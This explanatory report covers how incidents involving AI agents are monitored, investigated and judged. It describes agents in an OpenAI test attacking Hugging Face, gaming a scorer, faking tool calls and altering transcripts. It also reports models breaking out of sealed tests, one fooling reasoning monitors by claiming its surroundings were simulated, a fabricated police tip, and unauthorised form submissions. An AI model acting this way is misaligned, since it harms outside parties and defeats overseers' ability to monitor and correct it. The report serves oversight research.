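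The jury was given the code, the full written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, none of which a monitor of real traffic could count on having in full. On the 59 test cases for the smallest of the three models, the jury's label matched the human one 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" without reading it would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three models, the jury labelled only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect, and its agreement with the human labels had a κ of 0.16 to 0.29. An independent expert working from the same material agreed with the human labeller at a κ of 0.56.

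In one case, a model claimed that hidden null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text) would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted the claim. It was coherent but wrong, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character. A stricter rubric that required quotes from the code as evidence didn't solve the problem, because the jury then approved almost nothing.

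This is a small study of one difficult subject. When the labels were reduced to correct or not correct, the jury did slightly better than the baseline, though not significantly. Li and colleagues expect newer models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to make better monitors. They add that if monitors become better than human experts, agreement with those experts will no longer be a good test of them, and researchers will need other evidence, such as running the supposed attack to see if it works.

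In the second experiment, a monitor had to spot answers that a model had changed because the prompt cited a false expert opinion. The monitor got all 22 cases right, but so did a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. A company should try such a rule before it pays for a monitor or concludes that the monitor understands the model's reasoning.

Anthropic found a comparable weakness when it examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' live systems during tests that should have been sealed. It tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors caught two but would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably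 caught this behaviour. That is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the test itself and already knew which incidents it was looking for.

#### What these tests leave out

None of these agreement figures shows how often a judge flags harmless sessions, which is the number that matters most for a large product. By the rule of three, a judge that raises no false alarms on 100 harmless records could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%, or 300,000 false flags on 10 million sessions. To support the 0.1% rate in the worked example, a judge would have to review about 3,000 harmless records without a false alarm.

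Real judges can be much worse than that. The two that Kirgis and colleagues used to look for faulty benchmark tasks had false-alarm rates of 36% and 48%. These rates don't carry over directly to judges that look for bad conduct, but they are a good reason to measure a judge on a company's own harmless traffic before relying on it.

### What developers have published about their own review

Developers have disclosed little about how much agent activity they review, and most of what they have disclosed concerns agents that their own staff use. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* examines offline monitoring, in which developers review transcripts after an agent has acted. As far as GovAI's researchers know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring.

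Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists several channels for identifying events that need a judgement, including informal observation by staff, automated review of work done with its coding agent, checks on proposed code changes and reports from outside users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives coverage rates for the automated review.

| Internal traffic | What the judge reads | Share reviewed |
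|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning that shows signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | Input and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

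Claude models read the records. A second automated stage removes false positives and passes about 50 records a week to researchers, who examine them by hand. The process has the same structure as the worked example, with a very small human stage at the end.

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a judge has a one in 500 chance of reading any single event. If the same behaviour occurs in 500 separate records, the chance that the judge reads at least one of them rises to about 63%. Light sampling can therefore reveal repeated behaviour but will usually miss a one-off disaster. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, so the August figures may already understate its coverage.

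The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models, a setting had turned off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging of flags. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them retrospectively by running Claude Sonnet 5 over everything the contractors had typed. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Only 62 did not come from deliberate safety testing, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the review of those found no evidence of concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 would miss.

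The other search followed the break-ins during tests. Anthropic used an AI agent to work out which test runs might have had internet access, then scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The agent had overlooked a set of these runs. Staff discovered the gap while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, and then found a fourth incident. Even a perfect judge would have missed it, because the error was in choosing what to scan. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked which periods, models and tests the search covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

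Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The four incidents comprised seven test runs, or about one relevant run per 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Other incidents may have left no sign that the first stage could recognise. A random sample of the other 472 million transcripts would give an upper bound on how common those were, but by the rule of three, even a sample with no incidents could not rule out a handful.

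#### Testing the whole process

Developers test how much their monitoring misses by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the sort of harmful action they worry about, and checking whether the monitor flags them. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags these transcripts but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. In the worked example, the published figure would be 95%, although only 86% of the transcripts would reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this isn't very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases.

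GovAI recommends that developers publish the share of output they monitor in each kind of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Anthropic's coverage table provides much of the first measure. The synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, which is hard to guarantee for behaviour nobody has seen yet.

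### Setting the threshold

Most classifiers and judges produce a score, and someone has to set the threshold above which a record goes to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more violations but sends more harmless records to reviewers. If a review costs £20 and a missed violation costs £50,000, a record is worth reviewing if there is at least a 1 in 2,500 chance that it contains a violation.

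By that measure, the company in the example should read all 10,000 or so flags from its first monitor, since about one in 106 is a real violation. The second review would lose money because it would save about 9,900 readings, worth £198,000, but miss nine or ten real violations, at a cost of about £475,000. It would save money only if a missed violation cost less than roughly £21,000.

Lowering the threshold further might still be a mistake. Suppose the monitor could catch 99% of violations if it wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions. The company would catch four more violations but have to read 90,000 more harmless sessions, at a cost of £450,000 for each extra violation. That is too much to make the additional flags worth reading, even though the average flag still would be.

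These calculations optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every real violation and that finding one avoids the whole loss. Someone who reads a hundred harmless records for each real violation will probably start to skim, and a deleted file may be unrecoverable by the time anyone looks. How much weight to give a missed violation is also partly a value judgement. A company can estimate the cost of restoring invoices, but a user's suicide has no market price, so the company may reasonably set a far lower threshold for reviewing signs of self-harm than for reviewing deleted files.

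Human review also intrudes on people's privacy. Each false flag may lead a stranger to read someone's medical worries or business plans, and a random sample consists almost entirely of records that show no problem. An automated second review reduces this intrusion, so it may be justified even when it discards some real cases. Companies can also hide names and account numbers from reviewers until a record proves serious.

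Some violations can be detected only by comparing sessions, which adds to the conflict with privacy because it requires keeping data from past sessions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has caught several attacks on its customers' systems only by looking across many requests over time. It is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had chosen zero retention. This would give those customers some protection against stolen accounts, but they could no longer be sure that the developer holds no copy of what they typed.

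## Establishing what happened and why

In the deletion case, the log shows that the agent deleted 12 files outside the folder named in its instructions, but not why. The agent may have misread the instructions, the named folder may have contained a shortcut to the accounts folder, or someone may have left a text file on the drive with hidden instructions to delete the invoices. Somebody has to investigate before anyone can judge the case, because each explanation calls for a different fix and may change who is to blame.

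Investigators usually preserve the records, rebuild the timeline, test rival explanations and then state how confident they are in each finding. They move back and forth between these steps, since they often have to ask for more records to fill a gap in the timeline.

### Preserving evidence and rebuilding the timeline

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt this rule to AI systems. They rank the evidence from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived:

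1. the memory of the chips that run the model
2. the full text that the model received, including any documents the system looked up
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the working memory of the host computer
5. logs of requests and responses
6. the store of documents that the system searches
7. saved records of the agent's actions, and its long-term memory
8. the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
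9. the training data and the history of how the developer made the model.

Nobody can realistically recover what was in the memory of the chips running the model after an incident, because the next request may overwrite it. The text the model received survives only if software saved it at the time. Weights and training data last much longer, but they usually stay with the developer. As a result, people harmed by an incident often can't get the evidence that would best explain it.

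In the deletion case, the IT department would copy the session log, the folder permissions and the backup, compute a digest of each copy and record who handled it. It would also note which version of the model was running, because a developer may update or retire a model without notice. Anyone who tests the new version is examining a different system from the one that deleted the invoices. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want developers to provide "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and data that produced it.

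The next step is to put events from several sources in one order. Something as simple as a difference in time zones can make that order wrong. If the agent's log uses British Summer Time and the storage system's log uses UTC, each file will seem to disappear an hour before the agent gave the command to delete it.

### Testing rival explanations

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) provides a framework for generating explanations and deciding which records would test them. The framework draws on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. The table applies the framework's three kinds of factor to the 12 files.

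| Kind of factor | What it covers | A possible explanation | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools) | The scaffolding cut off the sentence that named the folder | The text that reached the model, and the change log for the scaffolding |
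| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The named folder contained a shortcut to the accounts folder | The folder's structure and permissions at 2 a.m. |
| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent noted the limit but ignored it to free more space | Its written reasoning and its actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws that an observer can see in an agent's output, without assuming that agents think as people do. They also expect the factors to combine, because weaknesses in the system and its surroundings lead to the final error. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI had trouble finding the cause. It suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

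When records are missing, investigators may be unable to choose between two explanations of a failure. EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported it, and Microsoft fixed it. According to Ezell and colleagues, public information doesn't settle whether the model wrongly treated the hidden text as a request from its user, or correctly identified it as an outsider's command and followed it anyway. Fixing the first fault might not fix the second. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the model's written reasoning and the logs of what it read. They would also need the change log to check Microsoft's repair. Even the written reasoning isn't conclusive, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

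If the same model is still available, investigators can also replay the task with one factor changed. They need to run it many times, because a single replay proves little. Suppose the agent strays outside its folder in 30 of 100 runs with the original instructions, but in only one of 100 after someone rewrites an ambiguous sentence. That would show that the ambiguity makes the error more likely, although something else may have caused the error on the night in question.

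### What each level of access can support

How far an investigator can get depends on which records they can reach. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access.

| Access | What the investigator can examine | What the findings can support |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Weights, training data and the process that produced the model, along with records of its use | A detailed account of causes, including faults in training |
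| Grey box | Logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls, but no weights or training data | A partial reconstruction and probable causes |
| Black box | Only inputs, outputs, timing and other visible behaviour | A description of behaviour, with low confidence about its causes |

They illustrate the levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses an agent from an outside provider. The agent begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. Using its white-box access, the provider traces the steering to poisoned examples in the model's later training and reports this with high confidence.

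The firm, with grey-box access, can show that a suspicious entry in its document store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its checks on transactions ran as configured. It reports medium confidence. The regulator, with black-box access, can show that the advice was harmful but can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what the model read. By then the provider has also updated the model.

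These levels are a rough guide, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their procedure on a body of real investigations. They caution that even white-box methods, such as estimating which training examples influenced an answer, can indicate a cause but not prove it. Confidence also depends on the question being asked. With grey-box access, the company can be highly confident that 12 files lay outside the folder, because it does not need the weights to establish that.

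A high level of access also does not ensure impartiality. The party with white-box access is usually the developer, which may have the most to lose from an unwelcome finding. An outsider may be more impartial but depends on the developer for evidence. Both problems arose in the largest published investigation of an agent incident so far.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal evaluation with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can attack software. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but many exchanged messages on an improvised message board. Hundreds went on to attack the live systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

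METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people from outside OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, under contract to METR, came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

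OpenAI agreed to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the nature of the test contributed, a question that OpenAI asked to add.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

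OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version of the report had over 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they mark in the text.

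In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's terms, the investigators had roughly grey-box access. They had the message board and transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, but not the weights or training data. They also couldn't query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't replay the incident with one factor changed. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

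The main events, in UTC, were:

- 8 July, 23:00: an agent set up the main message board.
- 10 July, morning: an agent obtained working Hugging Face credentials and shared them.
- 11 July: agents extracted data from a Hugging Face server early in the morning and gained much deeper access in the afternoon.
- 12 July, about 01:30: a large share of the agents stopped at once. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but don't know why.
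- 13 July: Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

### How the records became findings

OpenAI supplied a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. There were far fewer messages than that, because agents cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces and posted each piece separately. With help from AI agents, the investigators wrote rules to match common text patterns, such as an opening word that marked a question, and used them to sort the entries by type.

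For 7 to 13 July, the rules identified about 973,000 entries as pieces of 5,161 files. Roughly 70,300 others were questions, replies, results, coordination messages and automatic logs. About 75,000 more fitted no rule, though most looked like pieces of files. The published total of over 70,000 messages and files is therefore cautious.

#### Checking for missing transcripts

The first transcripts that OpenAI supplied, about 285 in all, came from searches for signs of intrusion. To find out how much these searches had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them, which showed that the searches had missed most of the relevant agents.

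On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that used the main board, and the published figure of about 1,200 participants fits that number. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and an author for six more. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they probably counted one message twice.)

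They conclude that their agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity. "About 95% or more" would be safer, because with one author missing out of 100, the true share of missing authors could still be almost 5% at 95% confidence. Parts of many transcripts were also missing, which left slightly more than 90% of the activity on record. This was still a great improvement on the first set, and without the random sample nobody would have known to ask for more.

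#### Classifying what agents did

An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the figure of about 700 attackers. It processed all the transcripts and classified agents as attackers if they attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help, for example by looking for exposed credentials. The count therefore includes agents whose part was small or brief. The investigators published no error rate for it.

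Sorting the messages by purpose was harder because most of them made little sense out of context. Sol picked out the most important messages that agents wrote or read and summarised them using the surrounding transcript. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages. METR considers that an overcount, probably because it included failed attempts to post. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages into 56 kinds of work.

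Terra seemed very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the investigators merged the two groups. The pattern-matching rules labelled 351 messages as automatic reports on the scorer, but the investigators expect most of those labels to be wrong.

Some figures depend heavily on what is counted. Under a strict test, at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, compared with around 50% under earlier, looser tests. At the height of the attack, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face, but the share was about 90% among messages that the classifier rated highly important.

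#### Why the agents attacked

The investigators conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. One piece of evidence comes from an AI agent, which read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged each reason they gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
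| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags are weak evidence on their own. Nearly all the agents mentioned the scorer, but nearly all also mentioned solutions or earlier attempts. When the AI chose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators found these two reasons hard to separate, since an agent might want another's records to learn how the scorer had treated them. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully. The sample also covers only agents that joined during one hour, after the attack had begun.

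What the agents already knew is better evidence. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they had little need to steal answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they thought they needed a way past that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched the check on, and the agents could have passed just by submitting their flags.

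The transcripts don't suggest that the agents thought they had permission, which is another possible explanation. The instructions restricted them to the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. The investigators found none that concluded the attack was allowed, although they searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this question. A search of the full set found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

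Ezell and colleagues' framework helps show how much of the cause remains unexplained. There is good evidence of contextual factors. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route, which gave agents a reason to look for other ways to pass. OpenAI also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. The cognitive errors include the mistaken belief about the scorer and the decision to carry on after recognising that the attack was out of bounds.

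Much less is known about system factors. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed requests from strangers on the board. Training was outside the agreed scope, so the investigators couldn't follow this up. They can explain why agents under these conditions turned to Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's models were disposed to act that way.

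### Where the findings are weakest

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each one from its neighbours. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

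The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to come in clusters, where they are easy to predict. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and where the method had estimated those times, it was within a few minutes. The order of events several hours apart is therefore fairly reliable, but when two agents acted within minutes of each other, it is often uncertain which acted first.

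The faked tool calls mentioned earlier, which appear in roughly 7% of the transcripts (at least 96), are another weakness. All those the investigators found looked like small, obvious tests, and where agents explained their interest in tampering, they wrote about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. But an early search for deception missed all of these alterations, and a later one missed at least one case the investigators knew about, so the investigators can't rule out subtler changes.

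The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages significantly, because they saw agents try but found no case where one succeeded. But they had no transcripts from those last days. Copying the board sooner, as the first rule of preservation requires, would have removed most of this doubt.

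The most serious weakness may be the use of AI to read the evidence. The investigators write, "We heavily delegated our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents." These agents ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators read selected passages and checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' account.

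The analysis agents made some errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

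The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they say they might not have noticed if it had. A model from another developer would have had no direct part in the incident, though it could still have shared Sol's leniency. Anyone with the data can count the messages again using fixed rules, but the account of motive depends much more on what Sol selected and how Sol interpreted it.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

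Critics argue that OpenAI set the terms too narrowly for the inquiry to count as independent. They point out that agents had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems outside the main period the investigators studied. They also object that the company under investigation controlled the evidence, could redact the report and would decide whether to invite outsiders again. One critic thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly unless OpenAI let them study how the coordination began.

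The investigators view the exercise more favourably, calling it "an excellent precedent" for outside investigation, and say OpenAI's staff answered questions openly during an unusually busy period. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice and raised its limits on their use of its models. Without the later visits, they would have missed most of the relevant transcripts.

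They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims.

The investigators' good access doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, because OpenAI could have denied them access. The restrictions don't make the findings wrong, though. The investigators chose their own methods, exposed the gap in OpenAI's first selection of transcripts and published many facts that embarrass the company. Their account of what agents did between 7 and 13 July deserves a good deal of trust, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's models behaved acceptably before or after those dates. Some critics want investigators to have a legal right of access, which is part of the question of who should give the verdict.

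OpenAI published its own report on the same day, drawing partly on the outside investigators' work. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. They also relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack, so the two reports are not independent sources, even where they agree.

The reports also differ in purpose. The outsiders concentrated on the agents' conduct, reasoning and cooperation, while OpenAI's report also covers remedies. OpenAI says it used what it had learned to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. The outsiders didn't test that claim or examine two matters that OpenAI had described at the Black Hat security conference: agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

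### What the investigators left unjudged

Most of what the investigators report is fact or explanation, although words such as "unsanctioned" and "malicious" already imply a standard. For the agents, that standard is their instructions, which allowed only one route. The agents took another, often while writing that it was out of bounds, so it is easy to judge that they broke their instructions.

The investigators record that on 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that they were already using to leave messages for one another. On 4 July the agents' heavy use caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests and switched to a fresh installation on 6 July, which OpenAI says erased the earlier messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by 17:00 UTC on 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

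The investigators' agreement excluded the question of whether OpenAI restarted too soon, and they don't say that it did, though a reader may well think so. To answer that question, a reviewer would need to know what OpenAI's staff had understood by 7 July, what precautions they considered and what a careful developer would have done in their place. A regulator would also have to decide whether the incident met any legal threshold for reporting. The transcripts aren't enough to answer these questions, because they record what the agents did and wrote, whereas people made OpenAI's decisions.

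## Judging one incident against a standard

Suppose everyone accepts the findings of the investigation into the deletion case. The folder named in the instructions contained a shortcut to the accounts folder. The agent followed it and deleted 12 invoices, which IT restored within three hours. The finance director considers the matter closed because the company lost nothing. The head of IT thinks the agent failed badly because it left its folder. They are judging the same facts against different standards, so more investigation won't settle their argument.

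### Four kinds of standard

The finance director is judging by the harm caused. Harm is what most people care about in the end, and a company can often put a price on it. But harm depends partly on luck. If the backup had failed that night, the agent would have behaved the same way, but the company would have lost a year's invoices.

The head of IT is judging by the scope of authorisation, meaning what the agent had permission to do. A reviewer can apply this standard even when no harm has occurred, though vague instructions make it hard to use. The agent may also need permission from more than one party. For example, a company can tell its agent to fill in a form on someone else's website, but the website's owner decides what the form is for.

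Developers also publish general rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Both broadly expect a model to respect limits set by the people it works for. Anthropic applied a similar expectation to the four break-ins that its models committed during tests. It believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them, but still holds that Claude should behave appropriately when other safeguards fail. In a description quoted by Forkast, Anthropic says it most wants a model to recognise that a target is real and stop without being told. Only the newest of the first three models Anthropic investigated did that. One drawback of such rules is that the developer writes them and can rewrite them. They also have to be general enough to cover every task, which leaves reviewers a lot to interpret.

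A reviewer can also ask what a competent person would have done with the same instructions and information. This standard includes expectations too obvious to write down. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a made-up tip about seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but didn't forbid submitting forms. The site's spam filter caught the tip, so it did little harm. The model broke none of its written instructions, but any competent person would know not to send the police invented evidence about a murder.

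The comparison with a person also has limits. Unlike a person who can call a colleague, an agent may have nobody to ask. A person also usually remembers making the same mistake yesterday, but a company can start a thousand copies of an agent that have no information about one another.

### Fixing the standard before the facts are known

If reviewers choose the standard after they have read the findings, they can choose one that gives the answer they want. A manager who bought the agent will be tempted to judge it by harm when the harm was small, and by its instructions when the harm was large but the instructions were loose. Even honest reviewers tend to judge the same decision more harshly once they know it ended badly, which psychologists call outcome bias.

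The company could have avoided the argument with a rule that any deletion outside the named folder is a breach unless a person has confirmed it. The rule would class a breach as serious if IT couldn't restore the data within one working day. Under that rule, the agent committed a breach that wasn't serious, and neither the finance director nor the head of IT could change the result by stressing a different fact.

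Written standards can have gaps, such as the missing ban on submitting forms in the Philadelphia case. The reviewer can still judge such an incident under a more general rule, but should state that no specific rule covered it. The company can then add a rule for future incidents. If it applies the new rule to the old incident without saying so, readers of the verdict can't tell whether the agent broke an existing rule or the company wrote the rule afterwards to fit the incident.

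### METR's scales for overreach and deception

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a catalogue in which each case receives a score under a standard fixed in advance. METR, whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, includes incidents in which an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. As of June 2026 it had 44. It scores each on two scales:

- **Overreach** is how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went.
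- **Deception** covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring. At the top, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. An automated judge, Claude Opus 4.7, then places each incident more precisely within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to do the same thing, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

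Of the 44 incidents, 25 have elements of both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if someone had applied it. METR reached this conclusion before the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents faked tool calls in some of their transcripts.

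The scales don't measure harm. If the agent in the deletion case didn't realise that the shortcut led out of its folder, it didn't knowingly exceed its scope, so it would score nothing for overreach, regardless of how many invoices the company lost. An agent that knowingly read one forbidden file and hid the fact would score on both scales, even if nobody suffered. An insurer would want a different scale, but these suit METR, which collected the cases for a report on whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning copies that run outside anyone's control. A concealed breach matters more to that question than an expensive accident.

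The counts also reflect where METR looked.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' capabilities | 18 |
| System cards (reports that a developer publishes about a model) from Anthropic | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR chose the 18 incidents from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting in a quick review. It had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. Anthropic's large share of the incidents may only reflect that it publishes more detail than its competitors. Many public accounts are short, which makes them hard to grade, and METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. Using Claude Opus 4.7 to score the incidents raises another doubt, because seven of them come from its own system card.

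### The 20 visa applications

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on cases in which its models had acted on outside websites in ways it hadn't intended. The same day, the US State Department confirmed that an Anthropic model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. All were incomplete and the department processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Anthropic had found most of its cases by reviewing old transcripts, and had then reported the matter to the government.

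Anthropic's account, as Search Engine Journal summarises it, covers two kinds of mistaken form submission. In one, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

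Anthropic didn't name the agencies, and the figure of 20 comes from the State Department. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) and Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) both connect the visa applications with the practice form. That is the more natural reading, but Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed it. The dates are also uncertain. Hoefer says the model filed the applications across May and August, whereas PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the last to May 2026.

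If the press has matched the two accounts correctly, the standards give these results:

| Standard | Findings that matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | The department processed no application and reported no compromised system | Little or no harm |
| Scope of authorisation | The task was to complete a practice form, and the model used the live one | Breach |
| The developer's rules | The model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping | Breach, though Anthropic rates it well below the break-ins |
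| A competent human | A person who couldn't open the practice form would probably have stopped and said so | Below the standard, unless the live site was easy to mistake for the copy |
| METR's scales | No account mentions concealment, and none settles whether the model knew the site was live | Overreach only if it knew; no sign of deception |

Each side in the public argument stressed the standard that suited it. Anthropic was judging harm when it wrote that its cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House was mainly judging permission when it called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. Unauthorized use can do little harm, so both can be right on those points. "Fraudulent" is harder to support, because fraud normally requires an intent to deceive.

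However, Anthropic didn't rely only on the lack of harm. It classed most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes the company's definition of this as a model working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely, and it has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. It would have had no reason to take either step if it thought the conduct was acceptable.

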